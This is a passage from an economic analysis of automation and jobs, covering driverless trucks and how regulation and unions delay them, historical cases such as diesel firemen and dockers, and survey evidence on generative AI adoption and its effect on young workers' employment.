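If people anticipate driverless trucks in the same way, trucking should now have fewer entrants, older drivers and higher pay. Cavounidis and colleagues find the evidence on employment and pay "very mixed". In one government survey, trucking employment fell relative to employment in similar jobs around January 2020 while pay rose, but another survey shows employment growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of heavy-truck drivers has also grown since the late 2010s.

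Drivers have clearly aged. The average age of people entering the occupation rose by about a year and a half between 2004–06 and 2020–22, although the pandemic disrupted hiring everywhere in the second period. Asking drivers whether they fear automation would not show whether that fear keeps people out of the occupation, because people who expect driverless trucks soon are the least likely to become drivers.

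The 2024 version of the paper looks for the same pattern across many occupations, using Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each one. Among occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013, employment in one rated certain to be computerised was about 20 per cent lower by 2019 than if it had grown as it did in one rated safe. But weekly earnings there rose about 0.6 per cent a year faster than in the safe one. If employers had simply wanted fewer people, pay should have lagged. However, many of the occupations rated at risk are badly paid, so higher minimum wages could also have reduced employment while raising pay.

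The most direct evidence comes from *End of the Road?* (Salman 2025), a study of how truck drivers responded to Waymo's robotaxis. It uses yearly counts of driving licences from 2012 to 2025 to compare California zip codes where Waymo carried the public with others in the same county where it did not. After Waymo arrived, the share of licences for heavy trucks fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point more than in the other zip codes. Waymo's cars do not haul freight, so Salman interprets the fall as drivers and would-be drivers revising their view of trucking's future.

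Heavy-truck licences make up 2.8 per cent of licences in the average California zip code, so a drop of 0.6 to 1 point, a fifth to a third of that share, is suspiciously large. Drivers who leave trucking usually keep their licence until it expires, so the count should change slowly. Waymo also chose where to operate, and truck drivers may have been moving out of those parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles as housing became more expensive. Salman controls for differences in income, density and education between zip codes, but these controls may miss rapid change within a neighbourhood.

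Salman's second test avoids part of this problem by looking at New York State, where Waymo offered no rides. It compares zip codes whose residents have many Facebook friends in Phoenix and San Francisco with those whose residents have few. As Waymo expanded, heavy-truck licences fell as a share of all licences issued in the better-connected zip codes. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure reduced the share by about 9 per cent of its average. The effect was larger among young people, as the obsolescence model predicts. Salman found no similar effect for bus or local delivery drivers. In American survey data, truck drivers in more exposed areas also worked longer hours and earned more.

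Salman extrapolates from New York to about 180,000 fewer truck drivers nationally, which is hard to accept. The estimate takes a 9 per cent fall in licences issued and assumes the same fall among all two million existing drivers. But New York licences last eight years, so a fall in new licences and renewals would take years to reduce the total by as much. The comparison also measures differences between places, which may overstate the national fall because trucking companies short of recruits in one place can hire in another.

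Together, the studies make it plausible that some young people are avoiding trucking because of driverless vehicles, but they do not establish how many. Salman suggests that the same reluctance may explain part of the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. If so, an occupation can start to lose workers before any machine can do the work, and a forecaster who treats falling employment as proof that the machine works will set the date it began working too early.

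Early departures leave fewer people for employers to dismiss later. They also raise wages, which gives employers more reason to automate, as Salman points out. The people still in the occupation when the machine arrives will be older on average. Among telephone operators, the switch to dial reduced employment most for older women.

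## Regulation, liability and organised resistance

Some young people may be avoiding trucking because of driverless vehicles. The truck drivers' union is trying to keep those vehicles off the road, and in August 2026 Teamsters California sued the state to overturn its first rules allowing driverless heavy trucks (Teamsters California, 2026). Laws and unions can preserve jobs for decades in a particular state or industry. But farm hands and factory workers had little such protection, and their jobs still took decades to disappear.

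### What each kind of protection does

A ban or a years-long permit process keeps a technology out of use and protects jobs only while it lasts. A rule that a person must be present lets employers use the machine but makes them keep the worker. Liability and insurance costs can make a machine too expensive to run, but once it is in use they don't protect the worker it replaces unless an insurer requires a person to be there. Unions and professions can bargain to delay a technology or to keep a job after its task has been automated, but they often settle for payments and guarantees to existing members while the occupation shrinks.

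The effect of a presence rule depends on what the machine saves. Suppose a truck costs $2.20 a mile to run, including 90 cents for the driver, and driving software costs 40 cents a mile. With an empty cab, the owner saves 50 cents a mile. With a driver still aboard, the software adds 40 cents a mile, so hardly anyone would buy it unless the driver could sleep while the truck drove, which would let the truck run for more hours a day. A presence rule for driverless trucks is therefore close to a ban. But diesel locomotives saved so much on fuel and repairs that railways bought them even when they had to keep an idle worker aboard.

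### Driverless trucks

For years California was the only state that prohibited large driverless vehicles, partly because unions objected, according to E&E News' *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The state lifted its ban on 28 April 2026, but a company must still test its trucks with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy them, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles, ten times the distance required for cars.

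Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026, and Kodiak is now running a handful of trucks, according to The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026). If five trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year, each stage would take a year. A commercial service could then open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, more than three years after Aurora opened its service in Texas. Twenty trucks could finish both stages in six months, which would cut the gap to about two years. These estimates assume that only miles driven in California count.

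That timetable may not hold. By March 2026, unions had pressed the Democratic candidates for governor to change course on driverless trucks (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks*). One of them, Xavier Becerra, promised to reverse the rules and won the election in November (Trageser 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*). The outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a 2023 bill requiring a human operator in every autonomous truck. Becerra takes office in January 2027 and could restore the ban before any company finishes its tests.

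The union and the state give very different figures for the jobs at stake. The union says around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules, according to Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. California has about 12 per cent of the American population. If it has the same share of the country's two million heavy-truck drivers, that is 240,000 people, so the union must be counting other jobs too. According to the lawsuit, the state estimated that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs. That may be right for the first year, when every truck has to carry a safety driver, but the estimate can't be extended to the following twenty years.

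Texas requires much less of companies. Since 28 May 2026 they have needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, but Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists no minimum test mileage, no fee and no expiry date. The company acknowledges a statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe condition if the system fails, and that they carry the insurance the law already requires for that type of vehicle. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public.

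Federal safety rules apply in both states. One requires the driver of a stopped truck to place triangles or other warning devices on the road, but an automated truck may have nobody on board to do this. Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024).

Aurora began running trucks with an empty cab only a few months after the refusal, so the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) overstates the rule's effect when it calls it a de facto ban on driverless trucks. The rule could still be expensive for a large fleet if companies had to keep staff near every route to attend to stopped trucks. In April 2026 Aurora asked for a five-year exemption, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* (2026). The rule has delayed driverless trucking by at most about a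 year and a half so far, because no driverless truck was ready to haul freight on public highways before spring 2025.

In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill would allow beacons and could override at least some state and local rules (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*). A separate bill, H.R. 4661, would override state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill*, 2026).

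Neither would have a quick effect. Congress extended the existing highway programmes only until 11 December 2026, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). By November, attention had shifted to writing a long-term bill in 2027, as *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) describes. The May bill would give the Transportation Department two years to complete its truck standards, according to *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* (Transport Topics). If Congress passed the same provision in mid-2027, the standards would be due in 2029.

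### Driverless taxis

California also regulates driverless taxis strictly. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and must meet separate Public Utilities Commission requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged. Arizona has required much less. Waymo's full-time service in San Francisco began in August 2023, less than three years after the one in Phoenix. California's permits probably explain only part of that gap, because San Francisco was also harder to drive in.

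Waymo's San Francisco fleet is now more than twice the size of its Phoenix fleet, so strict permit rules seem to matter little once a company has a permit. An outright ban matters more, as in New York State, where traffic law requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis in the state outside New York City. People in the city take roughly 20 million app-based rides a month, about thirteen times as many as Waymo provided in all of California in its record month. Counting from Waymo's San Francisco launch, the law has delayed driverless taxis in New York by at most a little over three years so far, and snow would have caused some of that delay anyway.

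Members of Congress introduced national bills on driverless cars in 2017 and 2021, and both failed. A third was pending in 2026, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo reached more than a dozen cities without a national law on driverless cars.

Britain was early to legislate for self-driving cars but slow to open its roads to them. A 2018 law made a car's insurer pay the victims of a crash that happens while the car is driving itself, though the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 moved responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to an authorised company. The government planned to allow pilot taxi services only from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. Phoenix had a driverless service years earlier without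 any comparable insurance scheme.

### Liability as a cause of delay

Britain's experience suggests that settling who pays for a crash is not enough to get driverless taxis onto the road, and Phoenix's suggests that they can get there without it. Liability may still make companies more cautious. In 2025 Aurora put an observer back in the cab of its truck, though no law required it. The truck's manufacturer cited prototype parts in the vehicle, and it is not publicly known whether the manufacturer was also worried about lawsuits.

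Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the clearest case of an accident stopping a driverless service. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo continued to operate driverless taxis in the city.

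It is hard to estimate from cases like Cruise how many years liability delays automation. Cruise faced a regulator, legal claims and heavy losses at the same time, and General Motors gave the cost of expansion as a reason for quitting the robotaxi business.

### What drivers want and how companies have replied

Ride-hail drivers in Atlanta want a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants for displaced workers. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, they also want limits on the number of robotaxis, more data from the companies and a ban on airport pickups. The fee would add 3 to 6 per cent to a $17 fare, which is about the median in San Francisco, so it would hardly slow Waymo down. The limits and the airport ban would protect more work, but Georgia law broadly permits driverless vehicles, so some of the demands would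 need the state's agreement.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says the company is recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of existing drivers. This amounts to shrinking the occupation by attrition. He says drivers in those cities are earning more, but the drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits. The union admits that its evidence consists of anecdotes and screenshots, and that higher petrol and insurance costs may be part of the problem.

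Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. Its cars could be doing the work of up to 8,000 full-time drivers. Split among 8,000 people, the fund would come to $2,500 each.

Truck drivers' representatives want human operators kept in driverless trucks, as well as compensation. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four in five Californian voters supported requiring a human safety operator in every driverless truck and delivery vehicle. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reports that one driver has made a similar case to Congress. The highway bill offers a workforce development programme instead.

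Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called California's rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the Teamsters' new course obstructionist (R Street Institute 2026, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*). Large trucking companies welcomed the proposed federal standard, but an advocate for small operators objected to it (Marquette 2026, *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*).

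### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives do not run on steam, but in 1937 the American firemen's union won an agreement that kept a fireman on most of them. Diesels outnumbered steam locomotives by 1952 and had replaced nearly all of them by 1960, so the agreement did not noticeably slow the switch to diesel.

The railways began campaigning against the agreement in 1959. A presidential commission sided with them in 1962, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let railways abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's posts on freight trains and in rail yards, but protected men with long service. The award took effect in spring 1964, and railways cut about 18,000 posts over the next two years. In 1972 the union and the railways agreed to phase out most of the rest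 by attrition.

The first large cuts came 27 years after the 1937 agreement, but there were few diesels for most of that time. The agreement preserved the typical fireman's job for about twelve years after 1952, when most locomotives no longer needed a fireman.

### Petrol pumps

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. By the early 1980s most American drivers elsewhere were filling their own tanks. Oregon relaxed its ban in rural areas from 2018 and lifted it statewide in August 2023, though stations in the more populous counties must still staff half their pumps. Oregon's ban therefore delayed self-service by about forty years, and New Jersey's has lasted longer. Lemire used the two bans to argue that some states might be slow to allow driverless trucks.

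A station open 16 hours a day with one attendant needs 112 hours of work a week, or about 2.8 full-time jobs. For every thousand such stations, the ban preserves about 2,800 jobs, minus any the stations would have kept without it.

### Lifts and docks

Resistance can also speed up automation. Push-button lifts existed in the 1890s, but large office buildings kept operators until about 1950, when automatic systems could coordinate a whole bank of lifts. In September 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff kept more than a million people from work for several days. Historians often credit the strike with helping to persuade landlords to automate. The United States had roughly 90,000 lift operators in 1950 and almost none within a few decades. Equipment, public trust and the unions all changed over the same period, so it is impossible to measure how much the unions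 alone delayed automation.

In 1960 the dockers' union on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for about $5 million a year from employers, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Containers then eliminated much of the work and the occupation shrank, but the agreement protected registered dockers from layoffs and preserved their incomes.

British dockers won stronger job protection, but most of their jobs still disappeared. From 1947 a national scheme gave registered dockers in most large ports a say in hiring and dismissal, and later something close to a job for life. Felixstowe, then a small port outside the scheme, grew into the country's largest container port. The number of registered dockers fell from nearly 80,000 in the 1950s to about 9,400 in 1989, when Parliament abolished the scheme.

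The dockworkers' current contract on the American East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, so the delay in full automation at these American ports will be at least 37 years. Much of that delay probably has causes other than the union. Automated terminals are expensive to build and often move containers no faster than staffed ones. The West Coast union has allowed automation since 2008, yet only a few terminals there have adopted it.

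### How much of the delay is due to regulation

Regulation does not seem to explain most slow displacement, because some machines with few legal obstacles also spread slowly. Tractors and electric motors each took roughly three decades to spread, though no law made farmers keep horses or factory owners keep steam engines. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, eight years before Aurora ran a truck there with an empty cab.

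A strict rule also has little effect on the national total if it covers only a small part of the country. The average national delay is roughly the years of delay under the rule multiplied by the share of the market it covers.

| Rule | Share of the national market | Delay where it applied | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service petrol bans in New Jersey and Oregon | 4% | 40 years | 1.6 years |
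| California's ban and permits for heavy trucks | 12% | 2–3 years | 3–4 months |
| Firemen on diesel locomotives | Nearly all | 12 years | About 12 years |

The first two shares are measured by population. California matters more than its share suggests, because many long truck routes begin or end at its ports. Still, only the firemen's agreement, which was made with a whole industry nationwide, delayed displacement across the country by close to the 15 to 30 years that new equipment often takes to spread. A federal law requiring a driver in every truck could have a similar effect.

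These comparisons may understate the effect of regulation, because companies invest less in a machine if they expect governments to keep it out of large markets. Driverless trucks might have worked sooner if Congress had passed a national law in 2017. But the companies missed their target dates even where the law let them operate, so the lack of a national law is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

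### Whether rules survive a large cost advantage

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has survived partly because it costs each driver so little. If an attendant earns $16 an hour and serves 20 cars in that time, the wage adds 80 cents to each fill. The firemen's agreement made a few large railway companies pay thousands of men they did not need, and the companies fought it for years until Congress intervened. In Britain, shipping lines could avoid the dock labour rules by using another port.

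Driverless trucks look more like those two cases. Saving 50 cents a mile over 100,000 miles a year would save $50,000 per truck. Across the 294,000 long-distance jobs that Viscelli thought automation could replace, the savings would be nearly $15 billion a year, enough to fund extensive lobbying. A handful of well-known cases suggest, but can't prove, that a costly rule lasts only if it covers all competitors and keeps strong political support. Even then, the firemen's agreement lasted only about a decade after most locomotives were diesel.

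### The case for the rules

The strongest argument for strict truck rules is that nobody yet knows how safe driverless trucks are. In the United States, large trucks are involved in roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human-driven trucks would therefore average less than 0.01 fatal crashes in 500,000 miles, the length of one of California's testing stages. Completing that stage can show that a driverless truck drives competently, but not that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. FMCSA had a similar reason for caution about beacons, since Waymo and Aurora wanted the exemption to also cover other companies and variants of the device.

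Permits might also make people more willing to use the technology. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* cites a survey in which over 70 per cent of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car. Few people had ridden in one at the time. Many passengers have since got over that fear, but a serious accident could bring it back.

Even a temporary rule gives workers time. The firemen's award let men with long service stay on, and a few extra years can be enough for an older driver to reach retirement. But a rule that keeps the occupation attractive may also draw in young people who will lose their jobs when the rule ends. Protecting existing drivers while warning new ones would avoid some of that harm, and the West Coast dockers' agreement did roughly this for dockers. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer, though, each year of delay will also mean more road deaths,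 and companies would need to drive the trucks hundreds of millions of miles to find out.

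## How fast AI is spreading at work and what has happened to jobs

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, has spread through offices much faster than driverless vehicles have on the roads, and American office workers need no permit to use it. Nearly half of employed Americans now use it for work, though only for a small part of their hours. It has had no clear effect on total employment so far. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen, but economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

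### Adoption by workers

The most useful series is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which is based on the economists' quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the third quarter of 2024, 33 per cent of employed respondents said they used generative AI for their job. The share fell to 31 per cent in the next quarter, then rose every quarter to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

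If generative AI use follows a logistic curve that ends at 100 per cent of workers, that pace implies a 10–90 time of about 15 years, which is ordinary for new equipment. If only 60 per cent of workers will ever use it, the same figures imply about nine years. Nobody knows yet what share of workers will eventually use it, so the data fit either estimate.

Many workers who use AI do so only occasionally. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, described in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year. 28 per cent used it a few times a week or more, including 13 per cent who used it daily.

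### Adoption by firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which added uses such as marketing and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the immediate jump in the share of businesses reporting AI use, from about 10 to 17 per cent, to the new wording.

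The bureau reworded the question again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The table's figures up to late 2025 come from Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*, and the later ones come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the bureau's series.

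| Period | Question covers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

Joining the figures from the first two wordings into one line makes it look as if firms rushed to adopt AI in November 2025. Under the second wording alone, adoption rose by about 7 percentage points in less than eleven months, which is still fast.

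Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption well over short periods. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months. By late June it was 21.7 per cent. The paper also reports that larger firms were more likely to use AI, so the 18 per cent of firms that used it that winter employed 32 per cent of workers.

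Firm and worker surveys are hard to reconcile. Firms that employ 41 per cent of workers told the Census Bureau that their workers used AI in some task. A firm counts even if only one employee uses AI, so the share of workers who use it should be well below 41 per cent. Yet Bick and colleagues found that 41 per cent of workers used it in the last quarter of 2025. Employees who use chatbots without their managers' knowledge could explain part of the discrepancy.

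Surveys of executives give even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Depth of use

Workers used generative AI for 6.3 per cent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and believed it saved them 2.2 per cent of work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In late 2024 the shares were about 4.1 and 1.6 per cent. Since 39 per cent of workers had used it in the previous week, the average user with a 40-hour week spent about six and a half hours working with AI and saved a little over two. These are workers' own estimates, and nobody has checked them against output.

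Bick and his co-authors also asked which tasks people used AI for, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises the results. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, including 87 per cent of computer research scientists and, less obviously, 49 per cent of laundry workers. But the share of people who use AI for a given task they do exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks, and exceeds 70 per cent in none.

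Few firms have reorganised around AI. Among those using it, 64 per cent told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about the business to do so, and 15 per cent had built new workflows. Most are much like the mill owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts.

Tabarrok reports that among firms where AI has taken over employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of them rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent in two years. These firms make up about a tenth of those that use AI, or roughly one in fifty of all firms.

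### Motors, computers and the internet

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, compare generative AI with three earlier technologies by counting the years from what they call the first usable product. They start the count for generative AI at GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

| Technology | First usable product | Later level of use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Niagara–Buffalo power line, 1896 | 10% of factory power after 8 years |
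| Personal computers | First mass-market models, 1977 | 25% of workers after 7 years |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42% of workers after 6 years |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 45% of workers after 7 years |

By this measure, generative AI has kept pace with the internet and is far ahead of the personal computer, which took 16 years to reach 46 per cent. The computer figures may overstate PC use, because the government asked workers whether they used any computer, and some used terminals attached to older mainframes.

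A different starting date changes the order. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, so one could reasonably start from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Counted from then, generative AI took three and a half years to reach 45 per cent of workers, while the internet had reached only 26 per cent five years after its commercial opening. Counted from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, the computer had reached 25 per cent after three years. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* uses these later dates and so finds that generative AI has spread unusually fast.

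The internet spread faster than AI when adoption is measured from the scientific breakthrough. Esposito and Zhang date AI's breakthrough to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and ten years later ChatGPT had only just appeared. They don't date the internet's breakthrough, but ten years after the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, 42 per cent of workers were using the internet at work.

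The comparison also mixes two kinds of measurement. The figures for computers, the internet and AI count people who use the technology at all, while the figure for motors is a share of factory power. The closest equivalent for AI is the 6.3 per cent of work hours in which people use it. By that measure, seven years after GPT-2, generative AI is slightly behind the electric motor at a similar age.

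### How economists measure exposure

Most studies of AI and employment compare occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do, without observing who uses it. The most common measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could finish in half the time with help from a language model or software built on one. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 19 per cent of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, according to Esposito and Zhang.

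An occupation's exposure to AI predicts only moderately well how many of its workers use it. In the full working paper behind the task survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested several exposure scores and found that the scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in adoption across occupations. One common prediction was that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 per cent do, probably because they handle confidential records.

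Some researchers use logs of chatbot conversations instead, but a log usually does not show the user's occupation. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations fall under "edit written materials or documents", a task that the government's database lists for occupations employing only 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer editing a contract is put in the same category as a professional editor. Errors like these make any effect of AI harder to detect, because some "exposed" workers hardly use it and some "unexposed" workers use it a lot.

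### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the records of ADP, which handles the pay of one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm. The August 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs since generative AI became widespread. The November 2025 version put the fall at 16 per cent. By June 2026 the gap had reached 19 per cent, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

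The 16 per cent fall is relative to young people's employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't show what share of these workers lost their jobs. If young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10 per cent, the actual fall would be less than 8 per cent. Employers could also have produced the whole decline by hiring fewer beginners, as German factories did when they installed robots.

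Employment among older workers in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses the same payroll data, shows that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by just 0.2 per cent across all ages in the year to June 2026.

Other data show a similar decline among young workers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, repeated the comparison with online career profiles and found a gap of 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for all ages by August 2026. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used government employment records and found a relative decline of 12.4 per cent among workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025. Three separate sources roughly agree, so young people's employment in these occupations has almost certainly fallen behind.

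The cause is much less certain. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, collect several reasons for doubt:

- The gap in the ADP data shrinks after controls for education, and part of it predates generative AI.
- Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, since higher interest rates may have slowed hiring in the same jobs.
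- Young workers in these occupations also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when no chatbot could have been responsible.
- In Denmark, young workers' employment fell too, but the fall was no steeper in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answered the point about interest rates in a February 2026 note. They found that exposed occupations were not especially sensitive to rates and that, after adjusting for firms' circumstances, the decline became statistically visible only in 2024. That timing fits AI better than the rate rises of 2022. But their measure of sensitivity was indirect, and *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) still describes the payroll findings as "Correlations, not causal".

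The Danish result counts most against the view that AI explains most of the gap, because it is the only one that compares workplaces by whether they encouraged AI use. It counts for less if employers cut junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, or if staff used chatbots just as heavily at workplaces that didn't encourage it. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall in young workers, but no study has yet isolated its share.

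### Studies that find almost no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who used AI. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with ones that did not, before and after chatbots arrived. According to Esposito and Zhang, the estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2 per cent two years after adoption.

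Users in that study saved only about 3 per cent of their time, so a large effect on hours would have been surprising. Humlum, quoted in Futurism, points out that someone who saves time on an e-mail may just spend it on another task. The study also followed people who already had jobs, so it could not show whether firms had stopped creating jobs for newcomers.

American firms report little change either. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. AI had increased employment at 2.3 per cent of firms and reduced it at 2.0 per cent, while the rest reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more of their functions were more likely to report cutting jobs, so the average could change as use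 spreads within firms. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years.

These answers can miss some losses. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not attribute it to AI, and a firm is unlikely to know that it lost customers because a competitor uses AI well.

Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries using official records of job gains and losses from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. In the average industry, existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 per cent of 2019 employment, while new workplaces added 16.2 per cent. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, meaning that AI could speed up another 12.5 per cent of their tasks, lost 1.1 percentage points more at existing workplaces (standard error 1.9). Their total employment grew by 0.85 points less (standard error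 0.98).

The 95 per cent range for that total runs from about 2.8 points less growth to 1.1 points more, so the comparison is compatible with a moderate loss, a small gain or no effect. The comparison is also crude because it groups together workers whose exposure to AI differs, such as an insurance company's programmers and cleaners. In computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed, employment has declined since late 2022, but technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway.

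### How large a loss these studies could miss

Meng and Chen, whose paper first appeared in March 2026 and changed substantially by November, work out how many lost jobs could go undetected. They begin with an extreme case, which they call full conversion, where every hour that workers say AI saves them becomes an hour of lost employment. In simplified form, their equation for an occupation is

change in ln(employment) = −qh

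where h is the share of its work time that people spend using AI and q is the strength of the response. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they use AI, so under full conversion q is 0.36. If people in an occupation spend a tenth of their time using AI, its employment then falls by about 3.6 per cent.

They then recalculated two published comparisons from the government's monthly household survey. One, based on work by the Budget Lab at Yale, found that employment grew about 1 per cent more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones between early 2022 and early 2026, with a 95 per cent range from 5 per cent less growth to 8 per cent more. They calculated that q could be as high as 0.39 in this comparison and 0.45 in the other, which is based on Chandar's work, compared with a full-conversion value of 0.35.

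Neither comparison therefore rules out that employers turned all the reported time savings into job cuts. Cuts on that scale would have removed 2.2 per cent of work hours, or the work of roughly 3 million people in a workforce of about 150 million. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, the household survey is compatible with a loss of that size and also with no loss. The comparisons are not evidence that 3 million jobs have gone, because the central estimate in both is a slight relative gain for exposed occupations.

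The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. One variant of the calculation appeared to exclude full conversion until Meng and Chen raised the number of random draws in their simulation from 499 to almost two million. They also made several choices about the data after seeing the results.

The studies' most important assumption is that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it rose only about a quarter as steeply. If the same is true of individual occupations, exposed and unexposed workers differ less in AI use than the studies assume, and the studies could miss even larger effects.

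A substantial fall in employment among young workers can also be hard to detect in an occupation's total. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a 19 per cent fall in their employment reduces the total by only 1.5 per cent, well below what the household survey can distinguish from zero. The ADP findings and the null results could therefore both be right.

### Why slow diffusion and no effect look alike

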